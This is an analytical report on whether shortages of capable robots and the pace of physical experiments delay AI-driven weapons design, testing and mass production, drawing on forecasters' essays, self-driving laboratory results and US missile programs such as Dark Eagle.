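# Robotics bottlenecks in weapons research and manufacture, and whether they delay military AI timelines

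## What has to be automated, and what counts as a delay

A military AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will make a particular military capability possible. Making weapons takes cognitive and physical work. The cognitive work includes designing a missile on a computer, scheduling a production line and analyzing test data. The physical work includes machining and assembling parts, taking prototypes to a test range and keeping the factory's equipment running. AI now does a good deal of the cognitive work, but the physical work still depends on machines, materials and human labor. A robotics bottleneck is any point where a lack of capable robots holds up the physical work. The delay is the time between AI being able to do the cognitive work and a country being able to design, test and mass-produce weapons without people.

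"The thinking" here means essentially all the work a person can do remotely, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do that work at a competitive cost. This definition combines two sources. Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) describes AGI as AI that is capable of human work and can compete with people on price, while a companion essay, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* (2026), describes it as a system that can automate essentially all remote tasks. Today's systems meet this standard on some tasks but not all. Binder notes, for example, that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. A system could meet the definition without controlling any robot arm, truck or factory.

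An American project from 2026 shows how far design can get ahead of the other stages of weapons development. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for US nuclear warheads, used a commercial AI model, two supercomputers and 3D printing to develop a flight test vehicle called Aires Tide. According to the NNSA (2026), the work was seven times faster than traditional manufacturing and cost a fifteenth as much, and in May its scientists twice dropped the vehicle from 32,000 feet over a proving ground in Utah. But Aires Tide is an instrument for measuring the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target. In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, the agency's head, Brandon Williams (2026), calls it a proof of concept and still describes thermonuclear warheads as taking years to develop.

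### Five milestones

Someone who gives a date for "military AI" could mean any of these:

1. Cognitive work: AI does the thinking that arms development requires, including weapon design.
2. Software gains: AI makes existing forces more effective through software.
3. An approved weapon: a new weapon passes its tests and the armed forces accept it.
4. Mass production: factories turn out the weapon in quantity with few workers.
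5. A self-sustaining arms industry: the whole chain runs without human labour, including its mines, power supply and machine tools.

Aires Tide is an early, partial example of AI doing the cognitive work. It has had two successful drops but is still far from being an approved weapon.

Software can improve weapons without any new robots. Jamming, for example, cuts the link between drones and their operators, and *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) lists onboard AI for navigation or target recognition as one remedy. A drone that already carries a suitable camera and processor may need only a software update.

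A new weapon, by contrast, has to go through qualification, the tests and approvals that a weapon, part or production line must pass before anyone accepts its output. This step may need few robots, because people can build the prototypes by hand, but the tests are physical, which limits how fast they can go. Mass production is a separate problem that matters most for munitions, the weapons that an army uses up, such as shells, missiles and one-way drones. At this stage, the munitions factory itself has few workers, but it can still buy its steel, electricity and machine tools from an economy where people do much of the work.

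A self-sustaining arms industry could not rely on an outside economy run by people. The closest published match is a milestone that Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed in January 2026 and called a self-sufficient AI population. The milestone is met if AI systems could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. They would have to repair power plants, mine quartz, turn it into chips and build the robots that do all this. The test doesn't cover weapons, so an arms industry would also need its own plants. It is also stricter than many military purposes require. A country that bought its chips from factories run by people would fail the test, but could still make its weapons with almost no manual labour.

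*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* gives a rough breakdown of the work such an industry would have to automate. It considers an American economy that only produces more machines, energy and factories, and uses a US database of occupations to split the jobs in that economy into tasks. More than half of the labour is either unnecessary there or could be done remotely, since it is largely paperwork, data collection and coordination. Operating vehicles and machines such as cranes accounts for 6%, and reading instruments or inspecting things for 8%. The remaining 33% requires movement and manual dexterity. About half of this hands-on work is in factories, and the rest is outdoor work, maintenance and repair, of which the last two are the hardest to automate. The categories are the essay's own, and an arms industry would have a somewhat different mix of jobs, but the proportions suggest that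 the bottleneck is mainly in the hands-on work.

"Without people" also comes in degrees. Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, measures them by how much a sector's output would fall if all the humans left. Farm output today would fall by 100%, even with tractors. Cotra calls a sector's machines adequate once the loss is anything less than 100%. They reach parity when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people would, and supremacy when output would rise without the people. An arms industry that had just reached adequacy would run without human labour but produce too little to be of much use in a war, so a forecast has to specify a level of output. Cotra warns that for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

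Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note from a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, describes an intermediate stage that needs hardly any robots. In this stage, called AI-directed human labour, people do the physical work while AI watches through cameras and microphones and tells them what to do. This could come before robot factories because it requires advances only in cognition. Nobody knows yet how many people it would take. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss a society that AI runs through workers with cameras and earpieces. Cotra suggests that a thousand unskilled workers might be enough. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, thinks it would take tens of millions.

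### Measuring the delay

A delay is the gap between the date when AI can do the cognitive work and the date of a later milestone. If T₁ is the first date and Tₖ the date of milestone k, then

Dₖ = Tₖ − T₁

Suppose, with invented dates, that AGI arrives in 2030, a missile it designed is approved in 2033, and an arms industry without human labour is running by 2042. Measured from AGI's arrival, the delay is three years for the missile and twelve for the industry. These periods overlap, so adding them would count the first three years twice.

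The milestones can arrive out of order. A plant that makes a shell the army approved decades ago could automate most of its jobs before any AI-designed weapon passes its tests. For software, the delay can even be negative, because AI well short of AGI may already help drones navigate.

This report counts delays from the arrival of AGI, rather than giving calendar years, to separate the effect of robotics from the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. Binder points out that nobody knows whether that will be in 2030 or 2050, and that a few years of slow adoption are negligible by comparison. The separation is imperfect because robots will keep improving before AGI arrives. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* suggests that if AGI arrives in 2036, millions of robots could already be at work. If the necessary robots were going to be ready in 2040 regardless of progress in AI, AGI in 2030 would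 face a ten-year delay and AGI in 2038 only a two-year delay, so a short delay may just mean that AGI came late.

Robotics is not to blame for the whole gap. Some of it is serial time, which nobody can shorten by running more work in parallel: an engineer who needs one test result before designing the next test has to wait for it, whether a person or a robot sets up the equipment. To isolate the part that robotics causes, imagine that capable robots were already plentiful on the day AGI arrived, and call the delay in that imagined world Dₖ*. The robotics share is then

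Rₖ = Dₖ − Dₖ*

Rₖ might be a small part of the total for a new warhead, but it could be most of the total for an industry that has to mine its own ore.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* divides the robotics share further. One cause of delay is a shortage of robot bodies, even if everyone knows which kinds to build. The other is that engineers don't yet know what to build for some of the jobs. More factories can fix the shortage while engineers develop and test the missing designs. A third cause, which has less to do with technology, is the time it takes to put robots to use. A robot that could assemble missiles adds nothing to an arsenal until somebody installs it, and both Cotra's milestone and the later military milestones count only automation that is already in place.

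### Arms, humanoids and the models that control them

Stanford University defines a robot as an engineered object that can sense itself or the world around it and have physical effects on that world. A robot moves by means of actuators, such as a motor with its gearing. Motors spin fast but with little turning force, so a robot's joints usually need a reducer, a set of precision gears that trades speed for force. A typical humanoid, a robot of roughly human shape, has 20 to 40 reducers, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI. The argument for the human shape is that doors, ladders, tools and workbenches all suit a human body.

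The standard factory robot is an industrial arm fixed in place, with a gripper, a welding torch or another tool on its wrist. Engineers plan its motions in advance, and the arm repeats them.

A person can also control a machine from a distance, which is called teleoperation. People have handled radioactive material this way since the late 1940s, and have since used it to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Teleoperation is slow and often clumsy, but it lets researchers judge a machine's body separately from its software. If a person can do a job by operating the machine remotely, its body is good enough for that job.

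Teleoperation also supplies training data. Engineers first train a robot foundation model on broad data, then adapt it to control robots on particular tasks. A common method is to have people teleoperate a machine through a task many times and train the model to imitate them. Such data are scarce. According to Stanford University, the largest robot datasets hold a million or so episodes (full records of one attempt at a task), while a large language model is trained on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Engineers hope broad training will produce transfer, meaning success with objects, places or tasks that the robot did not encounter in training. A robot would be general-purpose if it had enough transfer to take on new physical tasks in new places with little engineering for each.

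### Why factory robots have not settled the matter

The physical work of making weapons is still not largely automated, even though industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century and factories worldwide have installed millions of them.

Each robot arm does only one task. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) gives the example of an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times, which it can do because the frame always arrives in the same position. Traditional arms can neither see nor think, as Binder puts it, so somebody has to foresee or fix the problem when a part lies at an odd angle. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, fitting an arm into a production line costs several times as much as the arm itself, and the investment has made sense only for tasks with high volume and very little variation.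 People still do much of the remaining work, such as picking parts out of bins, fitting components together and routing cables, which bend differently every time.

By the same logic, a weapon ordered in small numbers, or one whose design keeps changing, is poorly suited to this sort of automation. The planning costs about as much for a hundred missiles as for a hundred thousand, and a new version may require redoing part of it. AI that could see the workpiece and plan its own motions would remove much of that expense, so the argument depends on general-purpose robots and not on how many robot arms already exist. As of early 2026, Rivière and Denain found autonomous handling in commercial use mainly for simple tasks in controlled places such as warehouses, and named transfer as the main bottleneck.

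### Who expects what

Binder expects robots to follow soon after AGI. The interview summary *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo, a forecaster, thinks superintelligent AI would create a robot economy in months. Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, also thinks the number of robots could grow "pretty fast" once they can do many physical jobs. Forethought expects an industrial explosion, a feedback loop in which automated factories build more factories and robots, but expects it to start later and move more slowly than the growth of AI. Lee and the roboticist Rodney Brooks are far more doubtful about the hardware, and Lee also expects deployment to take many years. In a debate with Lee, Cotra called self-sufficient AI more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gave a median of 50 years. Cotra recalls Lee saying that the necessary cognitive abilities might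 well exist within ten years. If that recollection is right, they disagree mostly about the delay between AGI and self-sufficient AI, rather than about when AGI arrives.

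## Why experiments limit how far AI can speed up physical research

Much of the disagreement about what happens after AGI is about how quickly AI could learn about the physical world. Even if an AI does all of a materials scientist's desk work, finding out whether a new battery material holds its charge still requires a person or a machine to make the material, put it in a cell and run the cell. Almost any new weapon requires experiments like this, but making more shells of an approved design does not.

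### The six steps of an experiment

To test a battery material, a team chooses a recipe, obtains the ingredients, makes a sample, runs it in a cell, measures the result and works out what to try next. AI shortens some of these steps far more than others.

| Step | What AI can shorten | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the experiment | Reading, calculating, comparing candidates | Very little |
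| Obtain materials | Finding suppliers, placing orders | Delivery, or making an ingredient that nobody sells |
| Build the sample | Writing instructions and machine programs | Mixing, machining, baking, cleaning equipment |
| Run the experiment | Spotting a failed run early | Chemical reactions, growth, wear, aging |
| Measure | Choosing settings, catching bad readings | The instrument's running time and the queue for it |
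| Interpret | Most of the work | A further measurement if the first is ambiguous |

Much of the time in the right-hand column is serial, so extra equipment doesn't shorten it. For example, a bigger oven lets the team bake a hundred samples at once, but each sample still takes just as long.

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude models designed small proteins to bind to 15 target proteins, which is how many drugs work. Designing such proteins has usually taken a specialist weeks or months per target. Claude spent 48 hours on a whole set of targets in one setup, and 24 hours per session on single targets in another. Two outside companies then had to make and test the proteins, which still takes weeks.

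Some laboratory delays come from chemists' workloads rather than the chemistry itself. In the same report, Claude also analyzed a routine quality check on a chemical sample. The two instruments took about three and ten minutes to run, and Claude turned their raw files into finished results in 23 and 19 minutes. The contract laboratory's own report arrived four days after the first measurement, although, according to its records, hands-on processing took only about two minutes per spectrum for one of the instruments. Its chemists analyze one molecule at a time, and other work comes up in between.

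### The speed-up formula

Let p be the share of a project's elapsed time that is physical, and suppose that AI does everything else k times faster. A project that used to take one year now takes p + (1 − p)/k years, so the speed-up is

S = 1 / (p + (1 − p)/k)

If the thinking becomes 100 times faster and physical work takes half of the project's time (k = 100, p = 0.5), the project goes only about twice as fast. If physical work takes a tenth of the time (p = 0.1), it goes about nine times as fast. Making the AI a million times faster raises these figures only to 2 and 10, because the overall speedup S can never exceed 1/p. Computer engineers call this rule Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much extra processors speed up a program.

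Suppose a protein project takes four weeks of design and four weeks of laboratory work. If AI cuts the design to two days, the total falls from 56 days to 30, making the project about 1.9 times as fast. Laboratory work then takes 28 of the 30 days, so further improvements in AI can save at most two more days unless they also shorten the laboratory work.

It is hard to know p for a real project. The formula uses clock time, not working hours, so each wait has to be classified by its cause. Waiting for a chemist's attention counts as thinking time, because AI can remove it, but waiting for a busy oven counts as physical time. The share also varies widely between fields. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where computers can check a candidate answer at negligible cost and often immediately, with biomedical research, where each test is slow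 and costly and settles only part of the question. Rapid progress in mathematics is therefore poor evidence about how fast AI could develop a new battery or engine.

### Doing fewer experiments

The formula assumes that a project needs as many experiments as before, which is probably too pessimistic. A researcher who understands the problem better wastes fewer of them. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes this a long way: if experiments are the bottleneck, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on designing the most useful ones and squeezing everything out of the data. If better choices and simulation cut the number of experiments by a factor m, the speed-up becomes

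S = 1 / (p/m + (1 − p)/k)

If physical work takes half of a project's time (p = 0.5) and AI speeds up the rest 100-fold (k = 100), cutting the number of experiments to a fifth (m = 5) raises the overall speedup S from about 2 to about 9.5. A project that was only a tenth physical would get about the same speedup without cutting any experiments.

Running fewer experiments saves time only if the ones eliminated were holding up others. Cutting a batch from 100 samples to 20 saves materials but little time, because the samples are in the oven together. If a team instead needs two successive batches rather than ten, it saves four-fifths of the wait. So m has to count successive rounds when it is used to estimate elapsed time.

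Researchers have measured something close to m in self-driving laboratories, where software chooses the experiments and machines carry them out in a loop. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 63 benchmarks from 42 studies. Many of the laboratories used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and picks the next experiment where the model predicts a good result or its prediction is very uncertain. The review's acceleration factor is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the software needs. This factor ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6.

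A factor of 6 would be enough for an elevenfold speed-up in the example above. But the comparison was usually with picking experiments at random, which no competent chemist does. Only seven of the 33 acceleration factors in the review came from physical experiments run for the comparison. The rest came from old data or computer models.

The software's advantage was smaller in the few comparisons with people. In one, experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature for making a material and the software needed ten, a factor of 1.3. If that were typical, S would be only 2.6. The software did better on a harder problem with ten variables. Fifty expert chemists were ahead for the first five experiments, but the software overtook them by the fifteenth and found the best conditions within 50, which none of the chemists did. Adesiji and colleagues also found that the acceleration factor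 tended to rise with the number of variables, but in their simulations noisy measurements sharply increased the number of experiments needed on the most complex problems.

AGI should beat these programs because it would start from everything in the published literature, while most of them had little information about the subject beyond the numbers they received. But every benchmark gave the software a fixed set of variables to adjust and a measurable target. Finding out why a prototype shakes itself apart is a less well-defined problem, and nobody has measured m for that kind of work.

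### When simulation can replace a test

Simulation is the most direct way to raise m, because a simulated sample needs no time in the oven. It can replace a test when scientists know the relevant equations and can solve them accurately enough. It can also work without a full theory if scientists have measured enough similar cases. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was trained on structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and scientists have used it to predict more than 200 million others. Forethought reckons that these predictions were in some ways equivalent to millions of researcher-years of experiments, and expects simulation to replace many experiments in materials science, biochemistry and robotics too.

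More intelligence may not help when the necessary data don't exist. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives the example of particle physicists, who have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Superintelligent physicists might do little better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Other systems are chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow until prediction fails. Even a very powerful AI could predict these systems only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.

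A new material or an unfamiliar flight condition can also fall outside the measurements a model was trained on. The model's prediction may still be right, but someone has to run a test to find out. A flight test vehicle like Aires Tide can be used for this, because it collects data that engineers would otherwise have to assume in a simulation.

In most cases, simulation probably improves the odds of success but cannot show for certain whether a design works. Claude screened its protein designs on a computer and chose the ones most likely to bind before any went to the laboratory. Of the 1,320 that the companies made, 354 bound. Anthropic puts the success rate at 22% to 35%, depending on the setup, compared with 10% to 15% for typical projects of this kind. The laboratory therefore has to test roughly half as many designs for each success. But it tests them side by side, so the project still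 takes weeks even with fewer designs. For one target, a large and flexible bacterial protein, the laboratory tested 90 designs that had passed the computer screening and could not confirm that any of them bound.

### A century of progress in ten years?

Amodei suggests thinking about these limits as economists think about labor or land. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots does little good once it has run out of planes. In the same way, the "marginal returns to intelligence" are the gains from adding more intelligence while everything else stays the same. They shrink when something else is scarce. The essay lists five candidates:

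- the speed of the outside world, including how fast cells grow and hardware runs;
- missing data;
- systems too complex or chaotic to predict;
- laws and human habits;
- the laws of physics.

Even so, Amodei expects powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. One reason is that much of the field's progress comes from a small number of discoveries, often of new tools and methods. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than long searching. Many were also made later than they could have been. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. And since most such discoveries don't depend on one another, many teams could work on them at once.

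Amodei is very skeptical of a hundredfold speed-up, because each round of work on experiments or hardware takes a certain amount of time, and people need some minimum number of rounds to learn what they can't deduce. In the formula, a tenfold speed-up with almost instant thinking requires p/m to be about 0.1, for example because half of the time is physical and AI needs only a fifth as many rounds. A hundredfold speed-up would require 0.01. Amodei also expects the limits to loosen over time as AI helps to invent quicker experiments, such as tests on cells that replace tests on live animals.

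Forethought estimates that achieving a century of progress across all of technology in a decade would take at least 600 times more research effort by the end of the decade. The requirement is so large because discoveries get harder as a field matures and researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. Human research effort grows by only about 4% a year. In Forethought's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold every year once it matches human effort, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. Forethought then rounds the requirement up to a thousandfold and multiplies it by ten to account for slowdowns from experiments and equipment, which still leaves AI with a thousand times more effort than it needs.

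That margin is less secure than it looks because the factor of ten is an assumption. If p/m is fixed, more thinking cannot make up for slow experiments. Once k has reached 10,000, raising it to ten million barely changes S.

Economists often use a gentler model, in which one input can partly replace another. If E is the amount of experimentation and C the amount of thinking, then research output is

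Y = [aE^ρ + (1 − a)C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where a is the weight on experiments and ρ sets how easily thinking replaces them. When ρ is negative and E stays fixed, even unlimited thinking can raise output by at most a factor of a^(1/ρ). With equal weights and ρ = −0.4, the ceiling is about 5.7. The essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* includes a calculation of this kind for AI research, where running experiments takes computing power. It arrives at a ceiling of about six, using a value of ρ that economists had estimated for labor and capital in American manufacturing. But nobody has a good estimate for AI research itself, and a value borrowed from factories may be just as misleading for materials or engines.

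Forethought has two answers. The first is that progress is an average across fields, so a century's worth could come from mathematics, computer science and other fields that need few experiments, even if medicine made no progress. This may well be true, but it doesn't help much with a military forecast, because a country that wants a better missile engine can't substitute progress in mathematics for it. Forethought itself expects slower gains where experiments are slow or expensive. The second answer is that E would grow, as people did more experiments under AI direction and robots later took over. This seems to me the more important answer, since it makes the ceiling depend on how quickly laboratories can expand.

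### What self-driving laboratories have done so far

Self-driving laboratories are the best available test of how much of the research cycle machines can already run. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) credits Eve, a robot system for drug discovery, with establishing the basic design. Software selects an experiment and turns it into instructions, machines carry it out, and the software updates its model with the results before choosing again. According to *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026), an announcement from the Swedish university Chalmers, researchers there have since added language models and automated reasoning to Eve. It now works on yeast biology and can also come up with the research questions.

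The most disputed result came from the A-Lab, a laboratory for making inorganic materials at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Its team reported in a 2023 paper that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days, running 21 experiments a day. A later critique, reported by Chemistry World, concluded that it had discovered no new materials. Part of the problem was that the A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. The method is quick, but according to Helix (2026), a Northwestern University publication, an unfamiliar pattern can come from a new material or from a mixture of two crystal structures.

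In January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published *Author Correction*, which explains that by "new" they had meant new to the software that predicted the compounds, and not necessarily new to science. They also rechecked the diffraction patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of 40 successes, found the other four inconclusive, and dropped one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The machines made most of what the team had asked for, which is useful, but the claim of discovery did not hold up. The compounds were made in 17 days, but it took people more than two years to work out what they were.

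The A-Lab is now much more productive. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) reports that it runs experiments at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, with an AI agent interpreting each result and proposing what to do next. People still improve the machines, set the direction of research and deal with breakdowns. A jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty ingredient container can stop the whole laboratory, and the robots can't always restart it. A graduate student then gets an alert, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem remotely.

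A larger experiment connected OpenAI's GPT-5 model to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory in Boston. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes the search for a cheaper way to make proteins using the contents of broken-up bacteria instead of living cells. GPT-5 proposed recipes, and software rejected any that the equipment couldn't carry out. Robots then mixed the ingredients on plastic plates with 384 wells, left them to react, usually for 20 hours, and sent the measurements back to GPT-5. Each plate held 78 recipes, with four copies of each.

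The team tested 29,527 different recipes on 480 plates in six rounds over six months, or about 36,000 recipes including its other tests. The best one made a standard fluorescent protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and yielded 27% more. Michael Jewett of Stanford, whose laboratory held that record, called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American.

It is harder to tell how much of this was due to GPT-5. Costs fell sharply in the fourth round, just after GPT-5 had gained internet access, data analysis tools and a copy of the paper describing the existing record, and Ginkgo's staff had improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, reports that Jewett considers the winning recipe broadly similar to the old one. But GPT-5 suggested one of the main savings, a cheaper set of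 chemical building blocks, before it had seen the paper on the existing record.

Jewett's group had tested 1,231 recipes, according to Buntz, and the GPT-5 project tested about 24 times as many, so the laboratory's success didn't come from doing fewer experiments either. The project is evidence that robots can run many experiments in parallel, but it doesn't show how large m is.

People chose the scientific problem, wrote the programs for the robots, bought new ingredients that GPT-5 had specified, and loaded and unloaded the machines. They also made the bacterial extract by growing bacteria in tanks, washing and freezing them, and breaking them open under pressure. When results varied too much between copies of the same recipe, staff tested by hand which solutions were clogging or dispensing badly. The $422 figure comes from small tubes that people filled and tested by hand, because reactions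 in the tubes get more oxygen and yield more protein than those on the plates.

Governments have begun to buy such laboratories. TBPN Digest's interview summary *Jason Kelly on Ginkgo Bioworks* (2026) reports that Ginkgo won a $47 million contract from the US Department of Energy to install 115 laboratory robots at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The contract is evidence of demand, but it gives little indication of how much the robots will speed up research.

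### What a general-purpose robot would change

A general-purpose robot could do much of the work still left to people at Berkeley and Boston: refilling containers, clearing jams, wiping up spills, preparing samples and carrying things between machines. It could also operate equipment designed for human hands. The A-Lab's team once had to attach a fake finger to a machine so the robots could start it. Better software can also solve part of this problem. Connecting a laboratory's equipment typically takes weeks or months, so Anthropic is testing a common standard that lets AI agents operate microscopes, robot arms and other devices.

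To see what this would do to the speed-up, split the physical share p into handling, h, and fixed time, f, such as the hours a reaction takes. If robots do the handling r times faster, then, with the number of experiments unchanged,

S = 1 / (f + h/r + (1 − p)/k)

A robot that works at a technician's pace could still get through the handling in about a quarter of the time (r of about 4), because it can work all 168 hours of the week and a technician works about 40. If handling takes 30% of a project's time and fixed processes take 20%, with k = 100 as before, robots with r = 4 would raise S from about 2 to 3.6. Infinitely fast robots would raise it only to 4.9.

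In the Ginkgo project, the fixed share of the time was probably small. If all the plates in a round reacted together, six rounds of 20 hours add up to five days out of six months. The rest went on preparation, shared equipment, new ingredients and deciding what to change. Better robots and faster thinking could shorten much of that, but they would do less to speed up research on slower processes.

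A laboratory can get much of the benefit of robots by hiring a night shift. Research employs far fewer people than mass production, and AI could direct technicians who have little training. A shortage of robots may therefore account for only a small part of the delay at this stage, at least in a country willing to pay for more staff. The shortage would matter more if AI generated more promising experiments than the available staff could carry out.

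Neither robots nor extra staff can speed up the reaction. In the Ginkgo project, the 20 hours sometimes stretched to 30 because the laboratory was busy, and more equipment could have removed only the extra 10. If a scarce instrument such as a particle accelerator already runs day and night, a robot that loads samples faster will be idle most of the time, and the only way to get more results is to build another accelerator. Aging is even harder to speed up, because although engineers can heat a material to age it faster, they need a model to convert weeks in an oven into years on a shelf, and they can check that model only against samples that have spent years on a shelf.

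## Testing and approving a new weapon

In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, US Navy officer Sean Lavelle wrote that AGI could shorten military innovation "from decades to mere weeks", but that laboratories, test ranges and production lines would then become the scarce inputs.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reports in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that the Pentagon's major programs now take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability. The average was ten years in 2019, shortly before the Pentagon rewrote its rules to speed up programs. These figures include design work and cover ships and aircraft as well as missiles.

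### From prototype to production line

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) describes three kinds of military test. Developmental tests check the design for faults. Operational tests show whether the weapon works in realistic conditions, and traditionally use the first small production batch. Live-fire tests measure what a weapon does to a realistic target, or how well a vehicle survives a hit. A missile goes through roughly the stages below, which often overlap. The last three columns are judgments, since nobody has measured these effects.

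| Stage | What sets the pace | Robots | Better AI | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Slow-to-make parts, skilled labor | Help with manual work | Fewer redesigns | Order parts early |
| Component tests | Queues for special facilities | Little effect | Fewer, better-chosen tests | Build more facilities |
| Range trials | Range bookings, sensors, supply of test missiles | Faster supply of missiles | Faster diagnosis of failures | Give the program priority |
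| Safety and aging tests | Test articles, waiting | Little effect | Better predictions | Accept a shorter shelf life |
| Approval of the design | Reviews, reports, staff | No effect | Most of the paperwork | Skip or merge reviews |
| Approval of the production line | Faults in early batches | More consistent work | Clearer instructions, better inspection | Accept early batches |

Hypersonic missiles, which maneuver at more than five times the speed of sound, face most of these constraints. GAO's *Hypersonic Weapons* (2024) lists the facilities they need: wind tunnels, chambers that test materials in extreme heat, tracks for measuring the weapon's effect on a target, and flight ranges. rebuilding.tech's *Closing the Hypersonic Testing Loop*, a policy essay, quotes industry participants who say nearly every suitable wind tunnel is booked at least a year ahead. Robots that set up the tunnels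 faster would shorten the queue only a little.

Prototype parts can also take a long time to make, such as the heat-resistant carbon material in some of these missiles, which takes months. Industry representatives told GAO that it takes this long because so much of the work is manual, but the material also needs a long treatment at high temperatures. Robots could take over the manual work but would not shorten the treatment. The Pentagon has partly funded an alternative process that could shorten it, so improving the chemistry may save more time than automating the manual work.

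Safety tests check, for example, that a munition doesn't explode when it is dropped, shaken or exposed to fire. These tests use up munitions, but most don't take long. Aging tests take longer, but they need not delay approval, because an army can approve a missile for a few years' storage and extend the limit as it checks older samples. Shelf life hardly matters in a war where missiles are fired within months of being made.

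### Crowded ranges and single-use missiles

Pentagon officials told GAO that they can flight-test hypersonic missiles only over open ocean, according to Defense News' *Flight test schedule for US hypersonic weapons at risk, says watchdog*. Sensors have to track the missile throughout its flight, and the boats that carry them can take weeks to get into position. Missile defense and intercontinental missile programs also use the same test ranges. According to rebuilding.tech, the United States therefore conducts little more than one hypersonic flight test a quarter, and preparing the safety analysis and instrumentation can take months. Uncrewed boats and aircraft could carry more of the sensors, but these vehicles are much simpler than general-purpose robots.

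Other missiles are also starting to fly too far for existing test sites. FlightGlobal reports that the AARGM-ER, a new Navy missile for attacking air defenses, can fly farther than most test sites can handle. Only one of its three tests in fiscal year 2025 succeeded, and in one of the others safety staff ended the flight after the missile was released.

Each flight also destroys a missile. The Army expects to use up 240 missiles testing a replacement for the Stinger, its shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile. The Air Force is building only 13 Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missiles in the prototype phase: seven for tests, four as spares and two that it could use in combat. The Air Force has already cut the planned flights from seven to five to stay within a five-year limit. Robots that made test missiles faster and more cheaply would let engineers fly more often and accept more failures.

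### Dark Eagle, 2021 to 2027

The Army's Dark Eagle is a hypersonic missile that it shares with the Navy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army's Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* (2026), the Army originally planned three flight tests before equipping a first unit in fiscal year 2023. The tests went as follows:

- October 2021: the booster rocket fails, so the part that glides to the target gets no test.
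- June 2022: a test of the whole missile fails.
- June 2024: the missile flies more than 2,000 miles across the Pacific, its first full success.
- December 2024: it succeeds for the first time from the Army's own launcher.
- March 2026: another launch succeeds, from Florida.
- January to March 2027: the Pentagon's test office expects to have enough data for a full evaluation.

A hypersonic missile covers 2,000 miles in about half an hour, so almost none of the 32 months between the first failure and the first success was spent flying. The program had to find the faults, fix them and get another missile onto a range. AI could probably speed up the diagnosis, but only to the extent that the sensors had recorded what went wrong.

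Testing and production also delayed each other. The Army and Navy paused production until the missile had flown successfully, which left them short of missiles later. Production problems then delayed the flight test of a slightly modified version. DefenseScoop's *GAO* article reports that "missing, inconsistent and unclear work standards" delayed the second unit's missiles by at least six months. Orders came in bursts, so the contractor couldn't keep the same workers in the same jobs from one batch to the next.

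Robots would repeat a job the same way in every batch, but only after someone wrote correct instructions for it. AI could also write better instructions for human workers, and much sooner. A factory that replaces its workers with robots also has to show that the new line makes equally good missiles, so automation adds a round of qualification before it saves any time.

The Navy's version of the missile is delayed because no ship is ready to launch it. GAO (2026) reports that work to fit the missile to three destroyers is 24 months behind schedule. Bath (2026), in Stars and Stripes, reports that unplanned work and funding gaps have delayed the first launch at sea from 2025 to 2027. The DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, says the final phase of testing will come after fiscal year 2030.

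Reusing approved weapons avoids much of this testing and approval. The Army's Mid-Range Capability fires two existing types of Navy missile from a modified Navy launcher. The Army received the first battery in September 2023, more than two years before it began to field Dark Eagle.

### Drones that soldiers test in combat

Ukrainian companies revise small attack drones in weeks. When Russian jamming starts to cover the frequencies a drone uses, crews tell the manufacturer, and the next batch may have a different radio or new software. The parts are mostly commercial, so a prototype takes days to build. A failed test flight may cost a few hundred dollars, and the front line is close enough to serve as a test range. Ukraine has also simplified its approval procedure for drones during the war.

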